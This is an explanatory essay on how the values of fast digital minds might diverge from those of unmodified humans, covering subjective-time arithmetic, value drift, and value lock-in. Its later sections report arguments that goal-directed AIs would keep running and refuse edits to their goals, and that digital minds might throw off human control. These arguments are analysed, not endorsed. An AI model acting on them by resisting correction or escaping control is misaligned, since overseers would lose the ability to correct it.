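# Value divergence between fast digital minds and unmodified humans

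## Fast digital minds, subjective time and what counts as a change of values

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Some would be whole-brain emulations, made by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it on a computer. Others would be new designs with no human original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but philosophers, economists and roboticists have written about the prospect since the 1980s, largely because software, unlike a brain, can be copied exactly and runs faster on faster hardware. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would go through a thousand years of thought and experience in one calendar year. In that time it might come to care about things that the people around it could neither recognise nor endorse.

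This worry usually arises in scenarios of a technological singularity, a period in which AI systems improve their own successors and capabilities grow explosively. Some people take no part and remain unmodified humans, whose brains nobody has altered, copied or sped up. They share a planet with minds that run so fast that a human sentence seems to take most of an hour. As the fast minds multiply, they or their owners may turn more and more matter into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

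Two familiar ways of governing the long-term future would then be harder to defend. One is to ask everyone concerned for consent, which is hard if the parties no longer understand what the others want. The other is to write present values into lasting institutions, but most later minds might not share those values.

### Moravec's patient

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the question its modern form. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial descendants had displaced it. He held that any mind hoping for immortality, whether or not it began as human, would have to keep adapting from the inside.

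*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes how a person might join that world. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces its signals. The patient, awake throughout, uses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient feels no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process one layer deeper. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind is in a computer with a control labelled "speed".

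Moravec then turned the control up a thousandfold and asked what else would have to change. The patient would have time to solve a falling object's equations of motion before deciding whether to catch it, but might be too bored to function. So one early self-modification would be to delay boredom. Longer trains of thought would require more short-term memory, and living through about a subjective century every month would require more long-term memory. Minds would then start to trade skills and memories, until each was a temporary mixture of fragments from many people and the concepts of life, death and identity had lost their present meaning. Each step has an ordinary motive, but probably few patients would ask for the end state while still on the operating table.

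The economist Robin Hanson supplied a different mechanism in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), "uploads" being emulations. He expected fast, cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, with most uploads coming to value life even when it was short or hard. No individual has to change its mind for that to happen. (Hanson has since argued that values drift without limit.)

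The number of possible digital minds depends on how much matter is used for computing. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec assumed one useful bit for every few atoms, about 10^56 atoms in the solar system, and 10^18 bits for a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings. On these assumptions, the solar system's atoms could encode more than 10^37 such minds.

### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters, about whether and when digital minds will be created. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only those with roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible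 in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Respondents then assumed that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how fast the digital mind population would grow. The median estimates were one year for it to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. The averages were much longer (almost 500 years for a trillion, even excluding those who answered "never") because a minority expected growth to take centuries.

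These numbers measure collective capacity for welfare, not the number of minds. If a mind's capacity is proportional to its speed, a million minds running at a thousand times human speed would match a billion humans, though some respondents doubted this relationship.

I would not rely heavily on the dates, and neither do Caviola and Saad, who warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

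Answers also varied by field. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and among AI and policy specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Respondents thought the first digital minds would most likely be machine-learning systems rather than brain simulations. If they are right, the first fast minds will get their initial values from training rather than from a person they were copied from.

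### The arithmetic of subjective time

Calculations of this kind multiply clock time by a mind's speed to get subjective time. They assume that the subjective time a mind experiences in a given period is proportional to the speed of its hardware, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Under their proposal, if a computer completes an identical run twice as fast, the mind has the same amount and kind of experience in half the clock time.

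| Speed relative to a human | One calendar day holds | One calendar year holds | An 80-year human life spans | An 80-year subjective life takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 days | 10 years | 800 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 1,000 years | 80,000 years | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,700 years | 1 million years | 80 million years | 42 minutes |

Writing is about 5,000 years old, so minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience as much time as all of recorded history in five calendar years. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as they have historically, but in digital rather than calendar time, no human could expect to survive them for a normal lifespan. At a thousand times human speed, one upheaval per subjective century would mean one about every five calendar weeks.

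### Why a thousand, and not ten or a million

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses the same thousandfold figure as Moravec. He describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", in which the typical worker runs at 1,000 times human speed and unmodified humans live comfortably on the margins.

Physics would allow higher speeds. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson notes that human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. Even if a program needed 10,000 of those circuit cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, the emulation would run a million times faster than the brain. Energy and cooling costs could lower the affordable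 speed.

Because brains are highly parallel, Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise only in proportion to its speed. Wherever that holds, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, so the choice of speed depends on other considerations. Ems running at less than a thousand times human speed would find their jobs changing before their careers ended, because the economy might double every few weeks. Faster ems would have trouble meeting, since even at a thousand times human speed, signal delays limit natural conversation to people within 15 kilometres of each other.

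*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) supports the expectation that digital minds would be fast, though it reviews computing in general and gives no figure for minds. Ordinary matter can switch state up to about 10^15 times a second before its chemical bonds break, and Sandberg places current computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits. There are incentives to close that gap because faster computing produces more output per hour, can deliver results before a deadline, and gives an advantage in markets where the fastest competitor takes everything. In share trading, delays fell from seconds to milliseconds within about a decade, and human traders can no longer compete on speed.

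The 80,000-year figure also assumes that the fast society lasts as long as a human life. Hanson's own extrapolation from past eras suggests that the age of ems would last a year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years at the typical em speed. That is still a long time for values to change, but it is at most a fortieth of 80,000 years.

### What a subjective year measures

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, accepts that an emulation could conceivably pack many lifetimes into hours, but he disputes that a pain is worse just because it feels longer. He asks what "feeling longer" could consist in. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, since someone who suffers for six minutes and believes it was five is no better off. A fast mind also need not feel that time is dragging, because it perceives the world in the way that is normal for it.

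One theory Mogensen considers is that felt duration depends on our awareness of how fast outside events unfold compared with our own thoughts. This requires some way to measure an amount of thought, and there may be no natural unit. Psychologists measure human working memory in "chunks", such as a word or a familiar date, but still have no precise definition of a chunk. This matters little when comparing human minds, but Mogensen writes that comparing very different minds starts to resemble asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. He does not conclude that felt duration is meaningless, though he discusses the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who doubts that any meaningful measure of it exists.

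*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends subjective time against Mogensen. If a spell slowed every process in a person's mind but did not slow their experience, they would experience a conversation before it took place. That is absurd, so subjective time must be able to differ from clock time.

Much of this dispute can stay open when the subject is values. Mogensen imagines that researchers record a woman's lifelong neural activity and later simulate it, on some runs in under an hour and on others over decades. He asks whether the pains of the woman, Simone, count for less in the short run. Her convictions at the end are the same on every run, because the same steps led to them. So "a thousand subjective years" has a fairly clear meaning for an emulation, namely as much processing as that brain would have done in a thousand years. The phrase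 is much less precise for a newly designed mind with a different architecture, and an exact ratio to human time may not exist.

Simone's simulation is a replay, but a living mind has to deal with a world that doesn't speed up with it. Sandberg points out that fast sensors receive a dim, noisy signal and that machinery responds slowly to fast controllers. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a thousand years between one winter and the next. In that time it could talk and argue at length with other fast minds but would get little news from outside. Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the speed of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. If he is right, fast minds would talk least to the people best placed to notice a change in the minds' values.

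He also holds that whether something keeps its identity depends more on how much it changes than on how much time passes. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, an economy that doubles every three weeks doubles only once in 57 subjective years. That is no faster than the human economy of the past century, which Karnofsky estimates in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* doubled every few decades. Life among the fast minds might feel quite stable to them while looking like upheaval to outsiders.

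### One long life or many short ones

Eighty thousand subjective years could belong to one mind or to a long succession of them. Karnofsky stresses that digital people need not age or die. Hanson thinks their minds would still grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At a thousandfold speedup, a career of three subjective centuries would last less than four calendar months, and 80,000 subjective years would take about 270 such careers in a row.

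Moravec argues that an immortal cannot survive unchanged, because competitors keep raising the standard, and that death differs from this slow erosion only in being abrupt. Hanson (2000) reposted the passage to a mailing list in *Re: Moravec article available*.

That may be true of the end result, but it leaves out whether anyone is there to object to the change. A mind that has lived through all of it can remember what it used to care about and regret the loss. It might even consult an earlier self, since Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes. Successors have only records of the earlier values. But digital succession need not resemble human succession. A human child learns its parents' values from scratch and imperfectly, whereas a copied adult starts with the original's values intact. Treating 80,000 subjective years as 3,000 human generations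 would therefore overstate how many errors occur as values are passed on.

### Four ways for values to change

A mind's values are what it cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. An emulation that loses interest in owning a house may not have changed its values, if it wanted the house only for security and now gets security from backup copies.

Suppose every emulation in a population starts out believing that keeping a promise matters in itself, and a thousand subjective years later hardly any mind in the population believes it. This could be value drift, in which the emulations excused a little more promise-breaking each century without any reason the founders would have accepted. It could also be an endorsed change. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds, and perhaps promises turned out to be a crude substitute for that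 openness. The change counts as endorsed if the founders would agree with it after hearing the whole story.

Under selection, promise-breakers would win more contracts and pay for more copies of themselves, so their outlook would become common even though no individual changed its mind. In the final case, replacement of the holders, the owners of the hardware would switch off the founders and run newly designed minds that never cared about promises. The owners' motive might be a cheaper licence, unrelated to anyone's values.

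Polls at the start and end would give the same figures in all four cases. Only the histories of individual minds can distinguish the cases, and actual histories would probably mix them.

Endorsement is the hardest of the four to define, because a mind may accept its next revision, and the revised mind may accept the one after that, even though the first mind would have refused the third. Moravec's patient is in this position, having agreed to less boredom and ended up as part of other people's memories. The whole sequence counts as endorsed if each step is judged separately, but it may count as drift if the original patient judges the end result. Almost any change can pass the stepwise test if the steps are small enough, while the end-to-end test requires a mind to judge matters for which it may lack the concepts. High speed makes the problem worse, since at a thousandfold speedup a mind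 that revises itself once per subjective year goes through a hundred revisions in about five weeks.

### Three senses of "unrecognisable"

The claim that future values would be unrecognisable can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

Some values would seem strange, but people would approve of them once they understood the reasons. For example, a mind that happily spends a subjective month studying etiquette before answering one awkward remark looks deranged. Most people would have no objection once they learned that the month took 45 minutes and that the mind had adjusted its own boredom.

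Unmodified humans would understand other values but reject them. Hanson's ems routinely make a copy of themselves to do a short task and end the copy when the task is done. They regard this as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. A present-day reader can fully understand that reasoning and still think that somebody has died. More explanation will persuade some readers, but the rest will still disagree for moral reasons rather than because they misunderstand.

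The remaining possibility is values that are not intelligible at all. Nobody can give a full example, but Moravec's merged minds suggest what one might be like. When fragments of many people combine for a while and then separate, it is unclear who holds a value or for how long, so there may be nothing definite to approve or disapprove of.

Speed can also push a value from the first group towards the third in practice. Suppose a fast mind reaches a moral conclusion after 500 subjective years of argument, and a human could follow each step. An unmodified human who would approve of the conclusion after hearing the full explanation would die long before the end of it. Karnofsky imagines digital people sending copies to study a philosophical question in depth and report back with a summary. A human could read the summary too, but would have to take most of it on trust.

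## The view that values drift without limit

Robin Hanson expects humanity's descendants to hold values very unlike today's, whether or not anyone builds a digital mind. He starts from three assumptions. The first is that humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. The second is that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change. The third is that the rate of such change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, as both past trends and the best theories of growth suggest.

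If culture keeps up with a fiftyfold acceleration, someone who lives through 80 years of it will see 4,000 years' worth of cultural change at today's pace. Descendants with strange values may therefore arrive while present people are still alive, and Hanson expects these descendants to be the stronger side in any conflict. He thinks it is far from assured that present people could retire to some margin of the new economy and live off their investments, as they might hope.

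The assumption about growth has the weakest support. Hanson sees a few sudden jumps in growth in history, which came with human culture, farming and industry, but so few jumps are a poor guide to when the next will come. Elsewhere he allows that it could take a few centuries. It is easier to believe that another jump will happen than to date it, since machines that outcompete people at nearly every job would probably be enough to cause one.

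None of this is specific to AI, and Hanson thinks that people who worry about drift shouldn't single AI out. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they claim that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want later, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill humans, and that few possible minds are joyful or valuable in any way. He objects that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom selection or culture has changed. Some people told him that AI differs because it might change faster. He replied that culture can also change quickly, and that he does not see why clock time should matter rather than the events that the minds live through.

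On that view, 80,000 subjective years of change are no worse if they happen within one human lifetime. This seems right for someone judging the end state from a distance, but wrong for an unmodified human who has to live beside the fast minds and whose safety and savings depend on what those minds come to want.

An anonymous commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* raises a different objection. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a good engine, and random changes ruin one, but an engineer can still improve it on purpose. Applied to values, the objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares can welcome descendants whose values change for good reasons while fearing those whose values merely drift. To answer this, Hanson has to argue that very little past change in values happened for good reasons, which he does believe.

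### Seven causes, and what a protected module would stop

Hanson uses "value drift" broadly. He thinks what happens in any part of the universe depends on what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what the universe allows. He counts shifts of power between actors as drift too, so his term also covers selection.

He lists seven influences on how values change. He also considers an AI whose values are stored in a protected module. This module is a small part of the system, has spare copies, and cannot be affected by changes elsewhere.

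| Influence | How it works | With a protected module |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Values bound up with entrenched systems change less | Grows stronger |
| Growth | Civilisation gains more influence over almost everything | Continues |
| Competition | Values that keep winning important contests become more common | Continues |
| Influence drift | Power moves at random between holders of different values | Continues |
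| Internal drift | An individual's values change in complex ways | Mostly stops |
| Culture drift | Members of a group change their values together | Mostly stops |
| Context | Technology, wealth and other conditions alter the other influences | Continues |

Hanson judges only competition and the three kinds of drift. The entries for inertia, growth and context follow from his descriptions. A module is a new source of inertia, much like the written standards he discusses in *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* English changed far more between Shakespeare's last play in 1611 and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818 than it has in the two centuries since, as grammars and dictionaries have spread.

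A module does not stop influence drift, as a small example shows. Suppose that half of all computing power belongs to minds that care about gardens and half to minds that care about mathematics, and that nobody's values ever change. Each subjective year, one percentage point of computing power shifts at random from one group to the other, with equal chance in either direction. It takes an average of 2,500 subjective years (50 times 50, the product of the starting shares) for one group to own everything, which is two and a half calendar years at a thousand times human speed.

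However, luck and competition can only change how common existing values are. In the same example, if every module is secure and every new mind receives a copy of an existing module, the population may come to favor gardens or mathematics, but not something that neither group had thought of. Drift can continue without limit only if new values keep entering the population, and with protected modules, those values would have to come from whoever designs the next minds. A single dominant institution might control that design too, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that values protected in this way could last for millions of years.

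### A random walk, with and without a pull

Hanson says that the historical trend in values looks like a random walk and that he sees no obvious limit to how far it can go. The following calculation illustrates what that claim requires. Its units are invented, so it does not estimate how far any real values move.

Suppose a society's values are a point on a line, with present human values at zero. Each subjective year, the point moves one unit left or right with equal probability. From position x, the squared distance from zero becomes either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average x² + 1. So the average squared distance rises by one each subjective year, and after N subjective years the typical distance (the square root of that average) is √N.

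An unmodified human society takes 80 steps in 80 years and ends up about 9 units from where it started. A society running a thousand times faster takes 80,000 steps and ends up about 283 units away. That is roughly 32 times as far, because distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Two fast societies that had no influence on each other would typically be 400 units apart, further than either would be from the humans.

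Adding a pull toward the starting point limits the drift. Before each random step, the society moves back by a fixed fraction k of its distance from zero. If the average squared distance is D, the next step makes it (1 − k)²D + 1. D stops growing at 1/(2k − k²), which is about 50 for a pull of 1%, so the typical distance levels off at about 7 units.

| Subjective years | No pull | Pull of 0.1% a year | Pull of 1% a year |
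|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 800 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| 8,000 | 89.4 | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| 80,000 | 282.8 | 22.4 | 7.1 |

With the 1% pull, a thousand times more subjective time moves the fast society only from 6.3 to 7.1 units from its starting point, and more time after that adds nothing. Hanson's claim therefore assumes that nothing pulls values back toward a centre, or that the pull is extremely weak. He supports this assumption by saying that he sees no obvious limits to human plasticity, which is weak evidence. A single lifetime is too short to reveal a pull of 0.1%, since after 80 years a society with that pull would be 8.6 units from its starting point and a society without it 8.9. Written history would be more useful if such distances could be measured, because after 5,000 years they would be about 22 units with the pull and 71 without it.

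At least two things could plausibly pull diverging values back together. One is the biology that all humans share, much of which a whole-brain emulation would inherit. The other is shared circumstances. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, describe cultures converging as they adapt to a common environment and to social norms, though not enough to erase differences that go back to prehistory. A newly designed mind in a virtual world might share neither biology nor circumstances with humans.

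The random walk could also understate the change. Suppose each step leans in one direction by a hundredth of a unit. The lean would add less than one unit over 80 steps, too little to notice, but 800 units over 80,000 steps, far more than chance would add. Moral change since the Enlightenment seems to have had a direction, toward wider concern for others, more equality and less religion. But if that was a response to industrial technology, the lean may last only as long as technology keeps changing in the same way.

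Hanson says that long-term values will look very wrong to you if your regard for other people's values falls fast enough as those values get further from your own. Drift may not disturb you much if your regard falls slowly, or if you care little about the distant future.

### Why Hanson would let digital minds change

In other essays Hanson treats drift as a problem that digital minds might solve. There he uses the word more narrowly, for norms moving away from those that help a culture survive. A farmer can try a new plough alone and keep it if it works, but nobody can test a new marriage norm that way, so harmful norms die out mainly when the communities that hold them shrink or copy more successful neighbours. Hanson thinks this selection has weakened because norms now change faster within cultures, few cultures fail, and those that remain have become more alike. He attributes falling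 fertility to this, expects a shrinking population to halt innovation, and estimates that before then the world will make a little over half a century's worth of progress, measured at earlier rates.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers whether digital minds modelled on humans would inherit the problem. As in his 1994 essay on uploads, he expects rapid copying to make selection much stronger. Wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it, and poverty, disease or war could again destroy a culture with bad norms. He finds cultural variety harder to predict, because cheap communication favours a single world culture but different groups might manage the transition from humans to digital minds in different ways. If digital minds inherit the human mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists, he sees no reason to expect a very different natural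 rate of internal drift, relative to the faster pace of everything else.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people who would not let capitalism run more of human life will let it run the world of AIs, and that competition there will be strong enough to end drift. That would not happen if people loved AIs enough to shield them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture by law.

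He proposes that humans accept digital minds changing their values in roughly the ways, and to roughly the degree, that biological humans would have changed without them. This would apply even if the digital minds changed much sooner. Otherwise, he foresees something close to slavery, in which frightened humans stop digital minds from forming their own cultures. He thinks that would leave the whole civilisation drifting, and could end badly for humans once the digital minds threw off control.

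The rule would be hard to apply in any dispute because nobody can observe what humans would have done in a world without digital minds. There is also a tension with his list of causes, which includes competition as something that moves values away from the present ones. The two positions are compatible only because "drift" means something different in each. Strong selection would add the pull that the random walk lacks, but toward whatever survives. If that point were 100 units from present human values, a 1% pull would bring fast minds close to that point and keep them there. The movement would have a limit, but unmodified humans might still find the result unrecognisable. One reader of the essay asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

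### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a menace because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and to create a worthless future. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he considers the extra fear arbitrary loyalty to one's own group. He argues that AIs will resemble present humans more than the pessimists expect, and that future humans will resemble present humans less than they expect.

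Hanson reasons that AIs will have fairly human values because they will fill roles designed for humans. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since training a system to do a job does not guarantee that it cares about what a human in that job would care about. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power.

He takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by the modern world. But if Hanson is right, and human values would drift even without AI until the future was worthless by present standards, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. That control could leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, so it need not freeze today's opinions.

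Hanson usually responds by asking whether we aren't glad that the Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith points out that almost any mind is glad to have the values it has. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be grateful that nobody had interfered. He thinks the better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had left later values alone. They would be on one traditional account, in which Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have come to agree with its abolition if someone had explained the reasons to him. Hanson can't use that account, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. He therefore has to say both that the Greeks would be horrified and that people today should follow their example.

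Carlsmith thinks some discomfort about control remains. He argues that steering which people come into existence is different from brainwashing anyone, but concedes that current AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing because it does not create a mind from scratch. The distinction is harder to rely on with emulations, because an emulation that wants to revise its values already exists, and stopping it would interfere with a particular person.

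Hanson's objections to stopping drift are mostly about the downsides. Stopping it would probably take something like a world government, which he considers too difficult and dangerous for now. According to a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, he also worries that the natural way to stop drift implies a quiet civilisation that settles no other stars for a billion years. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced the present if they had foreseen them. He cites nuclear energy, which the public pictured unusually vividly fifty years ago and largely rejected.

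These are good reasons to be wary of any particular scheme of control, but they do not answer the argument. If the uncontrolled future would be worthless, even a dangerous attempt to prevent it might be worth making. Hanson's better answer is to deny that it would be worthless, and in 2025 he said that joy and happiness seem likely to be common among future minds. That makes his tolerance consistent, but it weakens his warning about drift, because much that matters could survive however far values changed.

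### Societies that can edit their own values

In *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, a question posted on LessWrong in February 2026, the AI engineer Roger Dearnaley assumes that the usual fears about superintelligent AI do not come true and that the AIs reliably want what humans want. He then asks what happens when those AIs can also help humans change what they want.

Until now, he argues, human values have had a genetic part that is nearly the same everywhere and a cultural part that varies. Superintelligent AI would bring persuasive media tailored to each person, drugs that target every drive, genetic engineering and direct changes to the brain. The genetic part would then be as open to change as the cultural part. In terms of the random walk, such a society could remove the main pull on its values.

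AIs that follow human values as they drift would make the drift worse, because the AIs' own actions would alter those values. Dearnaley compares this arrangement to a self-driving car that is instructed to drive wherever a weathervane on its front points, even though the car's own movement disturbs the vane.

Dearnaley gives a modest example. If psychopathy turns out to be largely genetic and 2% to 4% of people have it, the majority would probably choose to edit it out of their children. Within a few generations, the AIs would be consulting a population in which nobody held the psychopaths' point of view. Dearnaley would support the change, though it makes him uneasy. But it permanently alters what counts as "human values", and the altered population then decides on the next edit. As with Moravec's patient, people could approve each step at the time, even though present humans would reject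 the end result. Dearnaley's personal guess is that such an outcome has a roughly 50% chance of happening.

General caution would not prevent unlimited drift. Halving the size of every step in a random walk quadruples the time needed to reach a given distance, which is a short delay for minds running a thousand times faster than humans. Dearnaley concludes that only an attracting force would work. He tentatively suggests building one into the AIs' final goal, so that when living people's wishes leave a choice open, the AIs refer to the instincts of an evolved species. He admits that any force strong enough to last would give one generation a permanent veto over its descendants.

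Some readers replied that a superintelligent AI would notice the problem and refuse to let values drift into something worthless. Dearnaley answers that an AI loyal to the people alive at the time would have no reason to favor the generation that first built it.

Hanson could say that culture already lets humans hold an enormous range of values, so editing adds speed and reach to a process that was never under control. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the past stability of human values came from genes. The new tools change little if culture could already lead people to any values. But if shared instincts have kept every culture within a certain range, the historical record Hanson relies on may badly understate how far the values of editable minds would drift, because it comes entirely from minds that nobody could edit.

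## The view that values can be fixed for good

Digital minds with enough control to rewrite their values could also keep them exactly as they are. No human society has been able to do this, because its members die and their children adopt only some of their values. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore think digital minds make lock-in possible, a state in which some values or institutions stay fixed for an extremely long time. Lock-in would require some minds or institutions that want to keep their values and are able to.

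### Why a mind would guard its values

The best-known argument about motive comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 applied microeconomic theory to machines with goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument as saying that any efficient goal-directed system will develop certain subgoals without being programmed to, whatever its main goal is. One is to keep running, because a destroyed system makes no further progress.

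A mind also has an instrumental reason to keep its goals. Suppose somebody offers to edit a mind that cares about gardens so that it cares about mathematics instead. The mind can predict that after the edit it would clear the gardens to make room for computers. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it refuses. *Institutional AI* (2026) states the general principle that an agent is more likely to serve its present goals in the future if it still has them then. Since the mind refuses only for the sake of gardens, it would accept the edit if the other party credibly promised to plant more gardens than the mind ever could.

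In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to check how widely Omohundro's claim holds. Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. This supports Omohundro, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent's desires will be preserved.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Omohundro's argument concerns only the choice of means, and they hold that this kind of rationality requires an agent to take the means to its current goals. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. No one offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she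 never failed to act on a goal she had at the time.

The obvious reply is that Ronya made a mistake on Monday. A critic in the LessWrong thread on the paper imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues had already argued in the paper that rationality "does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" at a goal one will have dropped by then. The critic's argument seems stronger, at least for minds that care how the future turns out, because Marian is ignoring a necessary means to something she wants now.

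Another participant in the thread attributes the disagreement to how a mind scores the future. Suppose the garden-loving mind can plant ten gardens a year for ten years. If it judges the whole decade by its present values, keeping them is worth 100 gardens and dropping them after a year is worth 10. If it judges each year by the values it will hold that year, its best plan is to edit itself at once to want something already plentiful. Southan accepts that AIs may well score the future in the first way, and that keeping a goal is usually useful. The paper claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid dropping one.

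So the objection does little to weaken the case for lock-in. People who want to fix a set of values only need to be able to build one kind of mind that preserves them, even if not every rational mind would. But the objection counts against assuming that any sufficiently clever mind will keep its values steady without anyone arranging it.

Emulations may also be poor guards of their values because those values compete with one another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that this line of argument treats an agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas real values are a mix that forces trade-offs. A person who loves both their work and their family may give up a little of one for the other many times without any single compromise looking like a threat to their values.

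### Storing values as whole minds

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask how an institution could use it to preserve its values for millions of years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed minds to preserve values better than emulations of human brains would. People's values change with their bodily condition (when they are starving, for example), with age, under social pressure, and when they meet new information or arguments. These tendencies probably helped human ancestors, because evolution gave people rough guides to reproductive success, and the most useful guides varied with age and circumstances. A designed mind need not share these tendencies, but an emulation would inherit them unless somebody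 removed them. Copies of an emulation might also come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness.

One proposal is to store values in minds, because writing leaves too much out. The people who wrote the Bible influenced the world far more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can now determine what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution that had stored an emulation of its founder could ask the emulation. One without emulations could train an AI to answer such questions by giving it a large record of the founders' views and letting it discuss edge cases with them at length.

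The stored mind must then survive hardware faults, which takes only a few copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and a program overwrites every copy with the majority version once a year. With three copies, the majority is bad only if at least two are corrupted. There are three possible pairs, each with a chance of about 0.001 × 0.001, so the yearly chance is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million.

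| Copies | Chance of a bad majority in one year | Chance of at least one in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

Every two extra copies cut the annual risk by a factor of roughly 300.

A running mind also needs protection against calculation errors. The simplest method is to run each part of a computation on several machines and pass on the most common output. To keep the error rate constant, the amount of hardware only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations. If a human-like mind takes 10^15 operations a second, a thousand subjective years take about 3 × 10^25 operations and a million take about 3 × 10^28. The longer run therefore needs only about 12% more redundancy, so hardware faults are a minor problem even for very fast minds.

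All these figures assume that copies fail independently. If an event that destroys every copy at once also has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the chance of losing everything within a million years is 63%, however many copies there are. The institution would therefore scatter its copies across the Earth and eventually through space, until only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could reach them all. *AGI and Lock-in* deals with attackers by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, with an exception for alien civilisations. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes this takeover by an immortal power from decentralised competition that settles which values are common.

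### When correct learning changes values

Error correction keeps a computer's data accurate and its programs running correctly, but it doesn't protect a mind's values when a correctly running program changes them. Five copies of a mind that keeps promises for their own sake could all read the same argument against promise-keeping and find it convincing. Their vote would then be unanimous, and the error-correcting system would preserve the new values as reliably as it preserved the old ones. The tiny probabilities in the table don't apply in this case because the copies fail together, as they would in a worldwide catastrophe.

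One possible defence is to keep the values separate from everything that learns, as in the protected module that Hanson considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this might work, but they point out that humans, the one clear example of general intelligence, seem to spread their values across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and experience alters these.

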